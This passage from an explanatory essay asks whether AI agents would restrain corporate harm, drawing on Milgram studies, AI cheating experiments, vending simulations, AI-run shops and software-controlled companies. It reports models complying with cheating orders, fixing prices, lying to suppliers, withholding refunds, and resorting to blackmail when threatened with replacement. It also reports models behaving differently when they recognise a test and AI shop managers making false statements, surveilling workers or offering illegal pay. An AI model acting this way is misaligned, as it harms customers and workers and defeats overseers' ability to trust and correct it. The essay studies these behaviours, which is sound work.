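A warning that a product might end the world also advertises how powerful it is. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic has filed a confidential draft for a possible share listing. Alberto mentions marketing ahead of the listing as one reading of Amodei's essay, though he takes Amodei at his word. Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei partly as a statement of Anthropic's position in the market. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Palisade that people were right to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

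Marketing could explain much of what chief executives say, but it can't easily explain why researchers with nothing to sell gave a median estimate of 10%, or why employees left well-paid jobs and told the public that their former employers were reckless. A company also wouldn't gain customers by announcing that its agents had broken into other businesses.

Public and legal pressure is a better rival explanation for the pauses. Altman and his colleagues signed the extinction statement in 2023 and went on building more capable models for three years. The pauses of July to September 2026 followed incidents in which agents had broken out of their limits, and some had attacked other companies. The incidents may have made the danger feel real to leaders. In that case their own stake in avoiding it would have prompted the pauses, much as exposure to unusual climate trends seems to have led some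 chief executives to cut emissions. But the incidents also left victims who could sue OpenAI and gave the public a reason to demand laws.

Americans were already worried about AI, with between 55% and 77% of adults in five national polls in 2026 saying that it was moving too fast or should slow down. In September, 68% of likely voters told Data for Progress that they supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, while 25% opposed it. The federal government was pushing the other way, so no law seems to have forced the pauses. But fear of lawsuits, lost customers and future laws could have led to the pauses even if everyone at OpenAI had expected to survive whatever happened.

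This account explains the length of the pauses better than fear of extinction does. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, long enough to repair the controls that had failed. Amodei thinks the industry needs a year or two, but no company has paused that long on its own.

### When AI systems do the research

Human employees signed the letter, gave the interviews and resigned. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the AI Impacts question to see whether they would give similar answers. Their median was also 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in the 2023 survey. Most models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

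The models were probably repeating what people had written, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns against treating their answers as beliefs. AI staff could therefore give the same warning as Hubinger without having a life to lose, and a company that no longer wanted to hear it could retrain them.

Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI systems are taking over part of the work of building AI. As that share grows, a company has fewer researchers who could delay it by leaving or tell the public what they had seen.

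## Experiments that give harmful orders to people and to AI systems

Few employees resign over what their company does. More often, someone refuses to sign a false report or carry out an order, and the manager has to drop the plan or find someone else. These small refusals limit corporate harm day to day, and a company that replaced its staff with AI would keep this protection only if the AI systems refused too. For more than sixty years, psychologists have measured how often people refuse harmful orders, and researchers have recently begun giving similar orders to AI models.

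### How often people refuse

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of learning. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a "learner" an electric shock for every mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising by 15 each time to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but the volunteers heard him cry out from the next room. Still, 25 of 40 went to 450 volts, about 500 times the proportion that psychiatrists had predicted.

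Milgram ran more than 20 versions of his obedience experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them and found that 43.6% of 740 volunteers obeyed to the end, though the rate varied greatly between versions.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
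| Volunteer holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Much harmful work in a company resembles the version of the experiment in which somebody else pressed the switch. A clerk who prepares invoices for a dangerous product never handles it and may not feel responsible for what it does.

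The version with friends and relatives comes closest to shared fate, because volunteers were told to harm somebody they cared about. Obedience fell from 63% to 15%, which fits the finding that companies pollute less near their chief executive's home town. But only 20 people took part, and three of them still obeyed to the end.

*Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) reports a safer version of Milgram's experiment with 70 adults. Burger stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first protests, because 79% of Milgram's volunteers who passed that point had continued to the end. According to The Psychologist, 70% of Burger's volunteers were willing to go further, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. If 79% of those willing had also continued to the end, about 55% of all Burger's volunteers would have reached 450 volts, compared with 65% in the version he copied.

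Burger also had some volunteers watch another person refuse. They obeyed as often as the other volunteers, which surprised him because most of Milgram's volunteers had stopped when two others did. One employee's refusal may therefore do little to encourage her colleagues to refuse, even if several refusals together would.

### A threat to the person giving the shocks

Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, tested the effect of a personal stake. They told half of their 40 Polish volunteers that the teacher and the learner would later swap places, so a volunteer who gave strong shocks could fear strong shocks in return. Eighteen of the 20 who expected to swap and 17 of the other 20 obeyed up to 150 volts, where the experiment stopped. An earlier, unpublished American study, which Grzyb and Doliński describe, had a similar result. Seven of 48 students refused when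 they expected to swap, and 11 of 48 when they did not.

The threat of being shocked may have been too weak to matter. Each Polish volunteer would receive shocks only for his own mistakes, and he could leave with his fee before his turn came. Each group also had only 20 people, so chance could plausibly explain any difference unless obedience among those who expected to swap fell to about half. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect, but a personal stake did not make people refuse in large numbers.

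### Whether the volunteers believed in the shocks

Some critics think Milgram's volunteers obeyed because they saw through the experiment. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. In recordings of the sessions, most obedient volunteers justified continuing by saying that the learner was not really being harmed, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*.

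Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris defend Milgram in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They found that obedient and disobedient volunteers reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real. Many volunteers were visibly distressed, which is hard to explain if they thought nobody was suffering. They also identified 20 replications around the world.

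Researchers can use real shocks to avoid doubts about whether volunteers believe the shocks are real. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes work in which volunteers were ordered to give real shocks to another person. One researcher tested about 800 people, and only 27 (3.3%) disobeyed. Those who obeyed may have trusted that a laboratory would not let them do serious harm, so the figure probably understates how often people would refuse to injure somebody.

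Perry and colleagues' result helps explain the case histories. If doubt about the harm makes people more obedient, a company can reduce refusals by keeping its staff uncertain. DuPont's managers had a memo that called long exposure to PFOA harmless, and Ethyl's managers had decades of reassuring research.

### Cheating on someone else's behalf

Milgram's experiments tested only people. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave the same dishonest instructions to people and to language models. They ran 13 experiments, most of them with a game in which participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results for one cent per point. An honest report paid 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes paid 60.

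The first experiments measured how much cheating people asked for. When 152 participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them. About 75% stayed honest when they had to write an explicit rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". That fell to about 50% when they chose examples for the machine to learn from, and to only about 15% when they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same figures.

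Vague orders made dishonesty easier. A manager who would never write "cheat the customers" might readily tell an AI system to maximize profit without asking how. Human staff can receive vague orders too, but they may ask what the manager means.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in plain English, some for a human agent and some for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the writers did not ask for more cheating from machines than from humans. Another 975 people acted as the agents. They could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Nobody told them whether the writer had meant the instructions for a person or a machine.

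When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied about 40% of the time. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79%.

One reason so many people refused here, when most of Milgram's volunteers obeyed, is that nobody stood over them. Obedience in Milgram's experiment also fell sharply when the experimenter left the room. The refusals here must have come mainly from conscience, since the cheating did the participants no harm.

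Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a more realistic task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their earnings and pay a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. The table shows what agents did when told to declare nothing.

| Agents | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Language models | 35% | 4% | 61% |

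The models refused outright as often as the people did. But many people softened the order by declaring part of the income, while the models mostly either refused or carried it out in full. In a company, staff who water down a harmful plan may prevent a good deal of damage without appearing to object.

A manager also takes a risk whenever a person refuses. Suppose a fraud needs five employees, and each one he asks has a 40% chance of agreeing. He would have to ask twelve or thirteen people on average, and the seven or eight who refused would know what he was planning. If he used AI agents that each complied 95% of the time, the first five he asked would all agree in about three cases out of four. An agent that refused would normally have nobody to tell. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, but the company would usually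 control the records.

The sums in these experiments were tiny, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. An employee who would give up 50 cents to stay honest might not give up her job, so the human figures are a poor guide to how often staff refuse at work. The small sums do not explain why the models complied more than people did.

### What an explicit prohibition changes

Köbis and colleagues tried to stop the models from cheating by adding one of three messages. A general message reminded the model that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. A more specific one called inaccurate reports of the die roll dishonest, and the strongest forbade misreporting "under any circumstances". They put each message either at the end of the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company can write for a model without users seeing them.

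GPT-4, the oldest model, became mostly honest after any of the messages in either place. The three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless the strict prohibition came at the end of the user's message. The same prohibition in the same place also worked best in the tax task, although milder messages at the end of the user's message were enough for every model except Llama.

This is a problem for preventing fraud, because the person who wants to cheat writes the user's message and has no reason to forbid cheating. A company could add the prohibition automatically, but it would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a separate rule for it, and a dishonest company would leave the rules out.

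Companies can also choose the agents that suit them. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. People preferred dishonest agents and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans.

### Models that run a simulated business

In the next set of tests, nobody ordered the models to cheat. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems run businesses, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model operates a vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version. The model orders stock, sets prices, and deals with difficult suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it holds after a simulated year, averaged over five runs, with no points for honest dealing.

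In a test of how well AI models run a vending machine business, the models were told to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" (Manthorpe, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500. When several models ran competing machines at one location, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. It also avoided paying refunds, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

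Later models did not steadily improve or get worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did, and that testers found none of the earlier deception. It also made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return of some of the old behaviour. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to turn a rival into a customer that depended on it for stock. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

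In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5 compete with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on a simulated San Francisco street. The models could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

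Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. Over six runs it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computing because there was no clear penalty. A human manager who expected no penalty might also ignore them, and people fix prices often enough to need a law against it. But a human manager usually has to consider that a penalty may come later, even if nobody mentions it.

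Reports disagree about which model won. Vending Times gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, $11,182, but TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won despite its refunds. They may be describing different tests. If TechRepublic is right, GPT-5.6 Sol treated customers fairly and still won, so an owner would have less reason to prefer the more ruthless model.

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tests (2025), AI models caused harm that no owner would have wanted. Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional companies as agents with access to company email. Some scenarios threatened the model with replacement, and others set its assigned goal against the company's plans. Models sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential documents, and telling them not to made this less common but didn't end it. Anthropic had designed the situations to leave few harmless ways out,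 so the results don't show how often such behaviour would occur at work. But they complicate the idea that AI staff would be safer with something to lose, because a model may harm people to protect its own position.

### When AI agents work as an organization

A company would probably divide its work among many AI agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams made from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the main models they tested.

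Ten of the 12 tasks asked for a consultant's proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. Each was based on a case in which a US federal agency had accused a company of breaking the law. The bank task was based on Countrywide, a lender that had pursued the same aim through discriminatory lending. The single agent wrote its proposal alone, while the team had managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other. AI graders scored every proposal for business value and ethics, using the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models.

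The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend news articles, and the false articles in its data drew more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Claude Opus 4.1 and the later Opus 4.5.

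| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

On all three kinds of task, teams using Opus 4.1 got better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically. People who rated 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing which came from teams also scored the teams lower on ethics, at 0.38 against 0.72, so the difference was not an artifact of the grader. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap on the consulting tasks.

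Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out what had gone wrong. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, mostly did their part without considering the ethics. They resembled the Milgram volunteers who read out questions while somebody else pressed the switch. When an agent objected, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it, so the final proposal left the objection out. DuPont's scientists and lawyers also objected to PFOA without stopping production, but they stayed at the company and kept their memories and emails.

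Software teams had reviewers who might have caught the problem. In one run, an agent proposed a method that would recommend as much misinformation as possible, and the reviewer approved it despite having written a more balanced method itself. Other reviewers often ran the existing tests and signed off.

In 90 variations of the consulting firm, the team's structure made little difference, but the choice of model made a large one. With Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics between single agents and teams nearly disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks. On the news task, both were more ethical with Opus 4.5, but the gap stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

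### Refusal without a personal stake

AI models sometimes refuse to do things that people have done. A single Opus 4.1 agent quite often declined to write the consulting proposal or proposed something else, although employees of real companies had apparently gone along with similar plans. The comparison is biased in the model's favour, because federal agencies did not bring cases against companies whose staff had stopped the plan in time. But the agent's refusals show that a system with no health, family or freedom to lose can still turn down a profitable request.

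Such refusals reflect the written principles that developers train models to follow, which a model can apply to strangers as readily as to anyone else. People often protect a friend or their home town more than they protect others, as participants did in Milgram's experiment when the victim was a friend or relative. AI staff could therefore be more restrained than people when the victims are far away, if they were trained well enough.

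Copies of one model also tend to refuse together. A manager whose employee refuses an order can ask another employee, but if a model reliably refuses, asking more copies won't help, and he has to find a different model or retrain this one. In Mohseni's bargaining terms, a developer whose models refuse can act like a whole profession that refuses at once. The same uniformity is dangerous when a model complies, because other copies are unlikely to refuse.

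Trained values can also change much faster than human ones. Burger found people almost as obedient as Milgram had found them 45 years earlier. Opus 4.8 mostly stopped using the deceptive tactics of earlier Claude models, but Fable 5 used some of them again within the same year. A routine upgrade might make a company's honest AI staff less honest.

Owners may not want to restore restraint within the company. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less, so a company that chose its AI staff by earnings would have picked an earlier model. Huynh and colleagues found a similar danger in the collective-risk game. Developers could limit this pressure by refusing to sell ruthless models, and governments could ban them, but either restraint would come from outside the company.

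### Whether the models know it is a test

Perry and colleagues' criticism of Milgram also applies to the AI experiments. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 recognized that it was in a simulation, and according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, so did the models in the Opus 5 test. A model that recognizes a game may treat a cartel as a legitimate move, since no real customer overpays. The instruction to maximize a bank balance, with no score for anything else, also makes the simulation look more like a game.

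Recognizing a test could equally make a model behave better, if it has learned that testers reward good conduct. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tests, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test than when it stated that the situation was real. The vending results may therefore exaggerate how badly models would treat customers, while tests that openly probe for blackmail may understate the danger. AI-run shops with real customers are better evidence on this point.

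## Businesses run by AI agents and companies without people

Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs have put AI agents in charge of real shops, with real money and customers who can haggle, complain or leave. These agents mostly gave too much away, which is the opposite fault to that of the agents in the simulated vending business.

### Project Vend

The first shop, called Project Vend, was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced part of its instructions in a blog post, also called *Project Vend*. In those instructions, Claudius was "the owner of a vending machine" and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

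In practice Claudius owned nothing. Anthropic later explained that Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The customers were Anthropic employees.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers. For a time it told people to send payments to an account it had made up. Around 1 April 2025 it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, and when staff questioned this it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

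Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer Claude models ran vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks that lost money became rare. Anthropic credits much of this to better tools and a rule that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It had also hoped that an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash would make Claudius less lenient. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

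Both agents nearly broke the law. An engineer asked to buy a large amount of onions the following January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if onions cost more by then, and the engineer would pay the shop if they cost less. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to be its security officer. It had no authority to hire anyone, and again a colleague corrected it.

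None of this put anyone in danger, and Anthropic's staff were often trying to provoke mistakes. But the corrections came from bystanders who read the messages and happened to know the law. An automated company that dealt with each customer privately would have no bystanders to correct its mistakes.

Anthropic also made Claudius check with a person before it bought anything, but this did not protect the stock. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test an installation in their newsroom, and they talked Claudius into giving everything away, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

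### A shop and a café

Andon Labs then tried a shop open to the public. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). They told Luna, which runs on Claude models, to make a profit. It chose the goods, set prices and opening hours, interviewed about 20 applicants and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026, but Luna had failed to schedule anyone to work that day (SFist, 2026).

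By September a little over $60,000 of the money remained. *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), from the German retail news site etailment, puts sales at about $20,000 over five months and the bill for Luna's AI model at about the same. The shop had therefore spent roughly $60,000. If that had covered both the AI bill and five months' rent, only $2,500 would have remained for wages, stock and fittings, so Andon Labs has probably been paying some of the costs separately. In that case the loss is larger than $40,000.

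Luna was careless with its staff's rights but not harsh. The OECD's AI incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists false statements, surveillance of workers and a mistaken attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. According to etailment, Andon Labs has had to step in several times because Luna overlooked labour law unless employees brought it up. But Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning.

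In August Luna dismissed a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a person, but Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, shows that much of the decision came from people. Luna had written an attendance policy, lost track of it and let the lateness go on for months. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the clerk was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought the lab had led Luna to the decision. The lab is the clerks' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

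News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that in July an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded no problem. Luna was then running on Claude Fable 5, which had formed price-fixing cartels in most of its simulated businesses. One incident is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model's behaviour in a simulation does not transfer directly to a real shop. Petersson is less reassured, because more ruthless models earned more in his company's tests and he thinks developers are increasingly training models to be that way.

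The clerks overrule Luna in small ways. One sometimes ignores an order to check the back room because doing so would leave the sales floor unattended. He feels that he is almost running the store while an AI keeps a checklist. A post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, describes dozens of daily decisions about orders, prices and schedules, most of them made without human input. Both accounts may be accurate, since an AI could make most decisions while people stopped the few that would have caused trouble.

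Two weeks after the shop, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and food permits, hired baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers. By May the café had taken in $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of its initial budget of more than $21,000, though much of the spending was on one-time setup costs, according to Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026). Mona often messaged staff outside working hours, which Swedish employers are not supposed to do.

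Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. An Andon Labs employee said Mona forgot its earlier orders because its memory was limited (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). The same fault would make an agent forget a safety rule, as Luna forgot its attendance policy.

The clearest case of staff having a personal stake in a decision involved 120 eggs, which Mona bought although the café has no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and the baristas replied that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas had a personal stake because they would have been standing next to the oven.

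### Start-ups that hire nobody

By late 2026 some founders were using AI agents for work they would once have hired people to do. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes Claudio Reiter and Leon Busch, who had built two automated biology labs and then told an AI agent to manage construction of a third. The agent controls a budget of about $500,000, buys the instruments and instructs the contractors.

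Helena Gagern, who runs an investment fund in San Francisco, told the newspaper about a start-up with no employees and a drug in animal testing. Its founder had left his previous company because he thought AI could do everything that people did there. AI agents chose the disease, did the research and designed the trial.

This is one investor's account of someone else's company, and neither business has yet shown that it can make money. Even so, the drug start-up changes who could object to a harmful plan. A conventional drug company employs toxicologists who might find a danger and refuse to hide it, as some of DuPont's staff objected to PFOA. At the start-up, only the founder could do so, and he has the most to gain if the drug sells. Regulators would still have to approve any trial in people.

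More such companies are likely. In September, Andon Labs released Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to AI agents with access to email, phone and banking. It is still a research preview with a waiting list. Owners who use it may not watch their agents as closely as a safety laboratory does.

The table lists who filled the other roles in each business.

| Business | Who could stop it | Suppliers | Physical work | Customers |
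|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs staff | Anthropic staff |
| Project Vend, second phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Outside sellers | Staff of both companies | Anthropic staff, then journalists |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Amazon, local artists and shops | Clerks | The public |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs | Wholesalers | Baristas | The public |
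| Third biology lab | Its two founders | Instrument sellers | Contractors | None reported |

### How a company could have no person in charge

All these businesses belong to somebody. Andon Market is part of Vendings and Stuff, a company that Claudius named and Andon Labs owns. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that a chain of ownership like this does not have to end with people.

In *Of Bitcoins and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Bayern considered software that owns digital money, which it can hold without a bank account. Such a program might grow rich by selling a service, but it could not sign a contract or own a building, because the law does not treat software as a person. A limited liability company (LLC) is a legal person and can do both. Bayern's route puts the software in control of one:

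1. Someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member, which is the legal term for an LLC's owner.
2. She signs an operating agreement, the contract that sets out how the company works. It commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She resigns, and the company carries on without any members.

A program could control a company, which is a legal person, without becoming one itself. Bayern (2016) argues that American LLC statutes appear to permit this because they leave founders free to organize a company almost as they like. A model statute that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, so the route works in those states only if the operating agreement can override that rule. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), by Bayern and co-authors, extends the idea to English, German and Swiss law.

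In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) rejects predictions that courts would refuse to recognize companies without members because they find the arrangement too strange, fear that robots will take over, or insist that law exists for the benefit of people. He also relies on the internal affairs doctrine, under which courts judge a company's internal organization by the law of the place that chartered it. If one place allowed companies without members, other places would probably have to recognize them. No court appears to have ruled on such a company, so his case still rests on reading the statutes. A judge facing an injured victim would have a strong motive to read them differently, or to hold the founder responsible for releasing the software.

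Other critics doubt that people would really leave. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. According to *Algorithms as Legal Entities*, VITAL only gave advice and people made the decisions. The agents in Andon Labs' shops do make decisions, but people there can still overrule them.

#### Whether anyone could punish it

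LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. He expects companies without people to do best in crime and terrorism, where he thinks they have the greatest advantage over companies that people control, since human criminals have to worry about prison.

Suppose a fraud would bring in $1m and has a 20% chance of discovery. If caught, the owner would pay a $1m fine and serve a prison sentence that he would give $10m to avoid. His expected loss is 20% of $11m, or $2.2m, so he would not commit the fraud. A company with nobody in charge can lose only what it owns. If it starts with $500,000, it has $1.5m after the fraud and an expected loss of at most $300,000. A program that pursued only money would commit the fraud, and could reduce its expected loss further by moving the money to another company first.

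The law would still have some effect. Software that tried to preserve its money might avoid crimes that were likely to be discovered, and a court could freeze its accounts or dissolve the company. But dissolving the company would not punish anyone, and a copy of the program could start again in a new one.

LoPucki argues that governments could not easily ban companies without people. A company can move its legal home quickly, and states and countries compete to attract companies with convenient laws, so a ban in one place would send them to another. Registering a company also gives the software an identity, so it can trade without revealing that no person is behind it.

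The software would still need customers, suppliers and a way to receive money, and most banks want to know who is behind an account. LoPucki's argument is strongest for services sold online for digital currency and weaker for a chemical plant, which needs land, permits and a crew.

#### The law now

LoPucki wrote in a legal newspaper in 2018 that scholars generally agreed that anyone could lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company. The law on this point has changed little since. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person, but Bayern's route doesn't require such recognition, because the company is the legal person. Delaware requires the directors of a corporation to be human, but it lets one company manage an LLC for another.

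Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would come closer to preventing AI systems from controlling companies. It would deny them legal personhood and forbid them from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. But it might not cover a company whose human manager had promised to follow an AI system's instructions.

Finding these companies has also become harder in the United States. A 2021 law required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country. Without that information, the government cannot tell whether anyone controls a company.

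### Davis on firms without employees

Davis (2026), a professor at the University of Michigan's business school, warns about a similar kind of company in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* but is less concerned with its legal form. He thinks the main elements of a company with no people already exist, and that it would pursue shareholder value as relentlessly as Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI turns the planet into paper clips.

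He starts with DoorDash, a delivery company with 23,700 employees and eight million couriers who are not employees, or about 340 for each employee. On such platforms, software hires, evaluates, pays and fires workers. The ratio overstates how much of the work couriers do, since many deliver only occasionally. If the average courier worked two hours a week, 340 of them would equal 17 full-time staff.

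Much of the essay moves quickly between current practice and forecast. The table separates them.

| | What companies already do | What Davis expects AI to add |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Nurses underbid each other for hospital shifts on an app; ride-hailing firms can pay two drivers differently for the same trip | Software that finds the least each worker would accept, using signs such as late bills or skipped medication |
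| Prices | In one test, 40 volunteers ordered the same items at the same time through Instacart and saw different prices | Charging each customer the most they would pay, such as a woman in labour who needs a ride to hospital |
| Suppliers | Apple has several Chinese firms competing to make each part | Automatic auctions at every step of the supply chain |
| Legal form | People can easily form anonymous companies | Companies under AI control that could hire people to hurt others |

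In 2016 Davis imagined a shop that auctioned its shifts to whoever would work for the least pay, and audiences laughed at him. Nurses in several American cities now use apps that work in nearly this way, which gives some support to his view on pay.

But all the practices he documents come from companies with human owners and executives. They show that people will use software to push down pay, so they are poor evidence that a company without people would behave worse. They do fit the idea that distance from the people harmed weakens restraint. The designer of an auction that lowers a nurse's pay never has to see her reaction, as a manager who cut it in person would.

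They also show that when workers are separate, a company can rely on all of them together without relying on any one of them. DoorDash would collapse if all its couriers stopped, but it can replace any one courier at almost no cost, like the competing suppliers in Mohseni's model.

Davis thinks governments could prevent the future he describes. They could count gig workers as employees, limit personalized prices, and require companies to disclose their owners and directors so that software could not take those roles. The first two would also help people who work for human-controlled companies.

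### Which people leave first

The real cases suggest that AI takes over screen work first and management next, though in shops and delivery firms it can take over management first. The drug start-up never hired the researchers such a company would usually need, so nobody had to be dismissed and nobody could resign in protest. Luna replaced a store manager while people still worked behind the counter. Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson's aim is to have no human "decision-makers", which would still leave people to do the physical work.

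The order in which jobs are automated matters because staff and managers restrain a company differently. A barista can refuse to put eggs in an oven, but she may never see the accounts or the emails to suppliers, which a manager would see. A company that kept its physical workers and automated its management would still have people who care about their own safety at work, but it would lose most of the people who could discover harm to anyone else. DuPont protected the workers who handled PFOA but kept quiet about the PFOA in the town's tap water.

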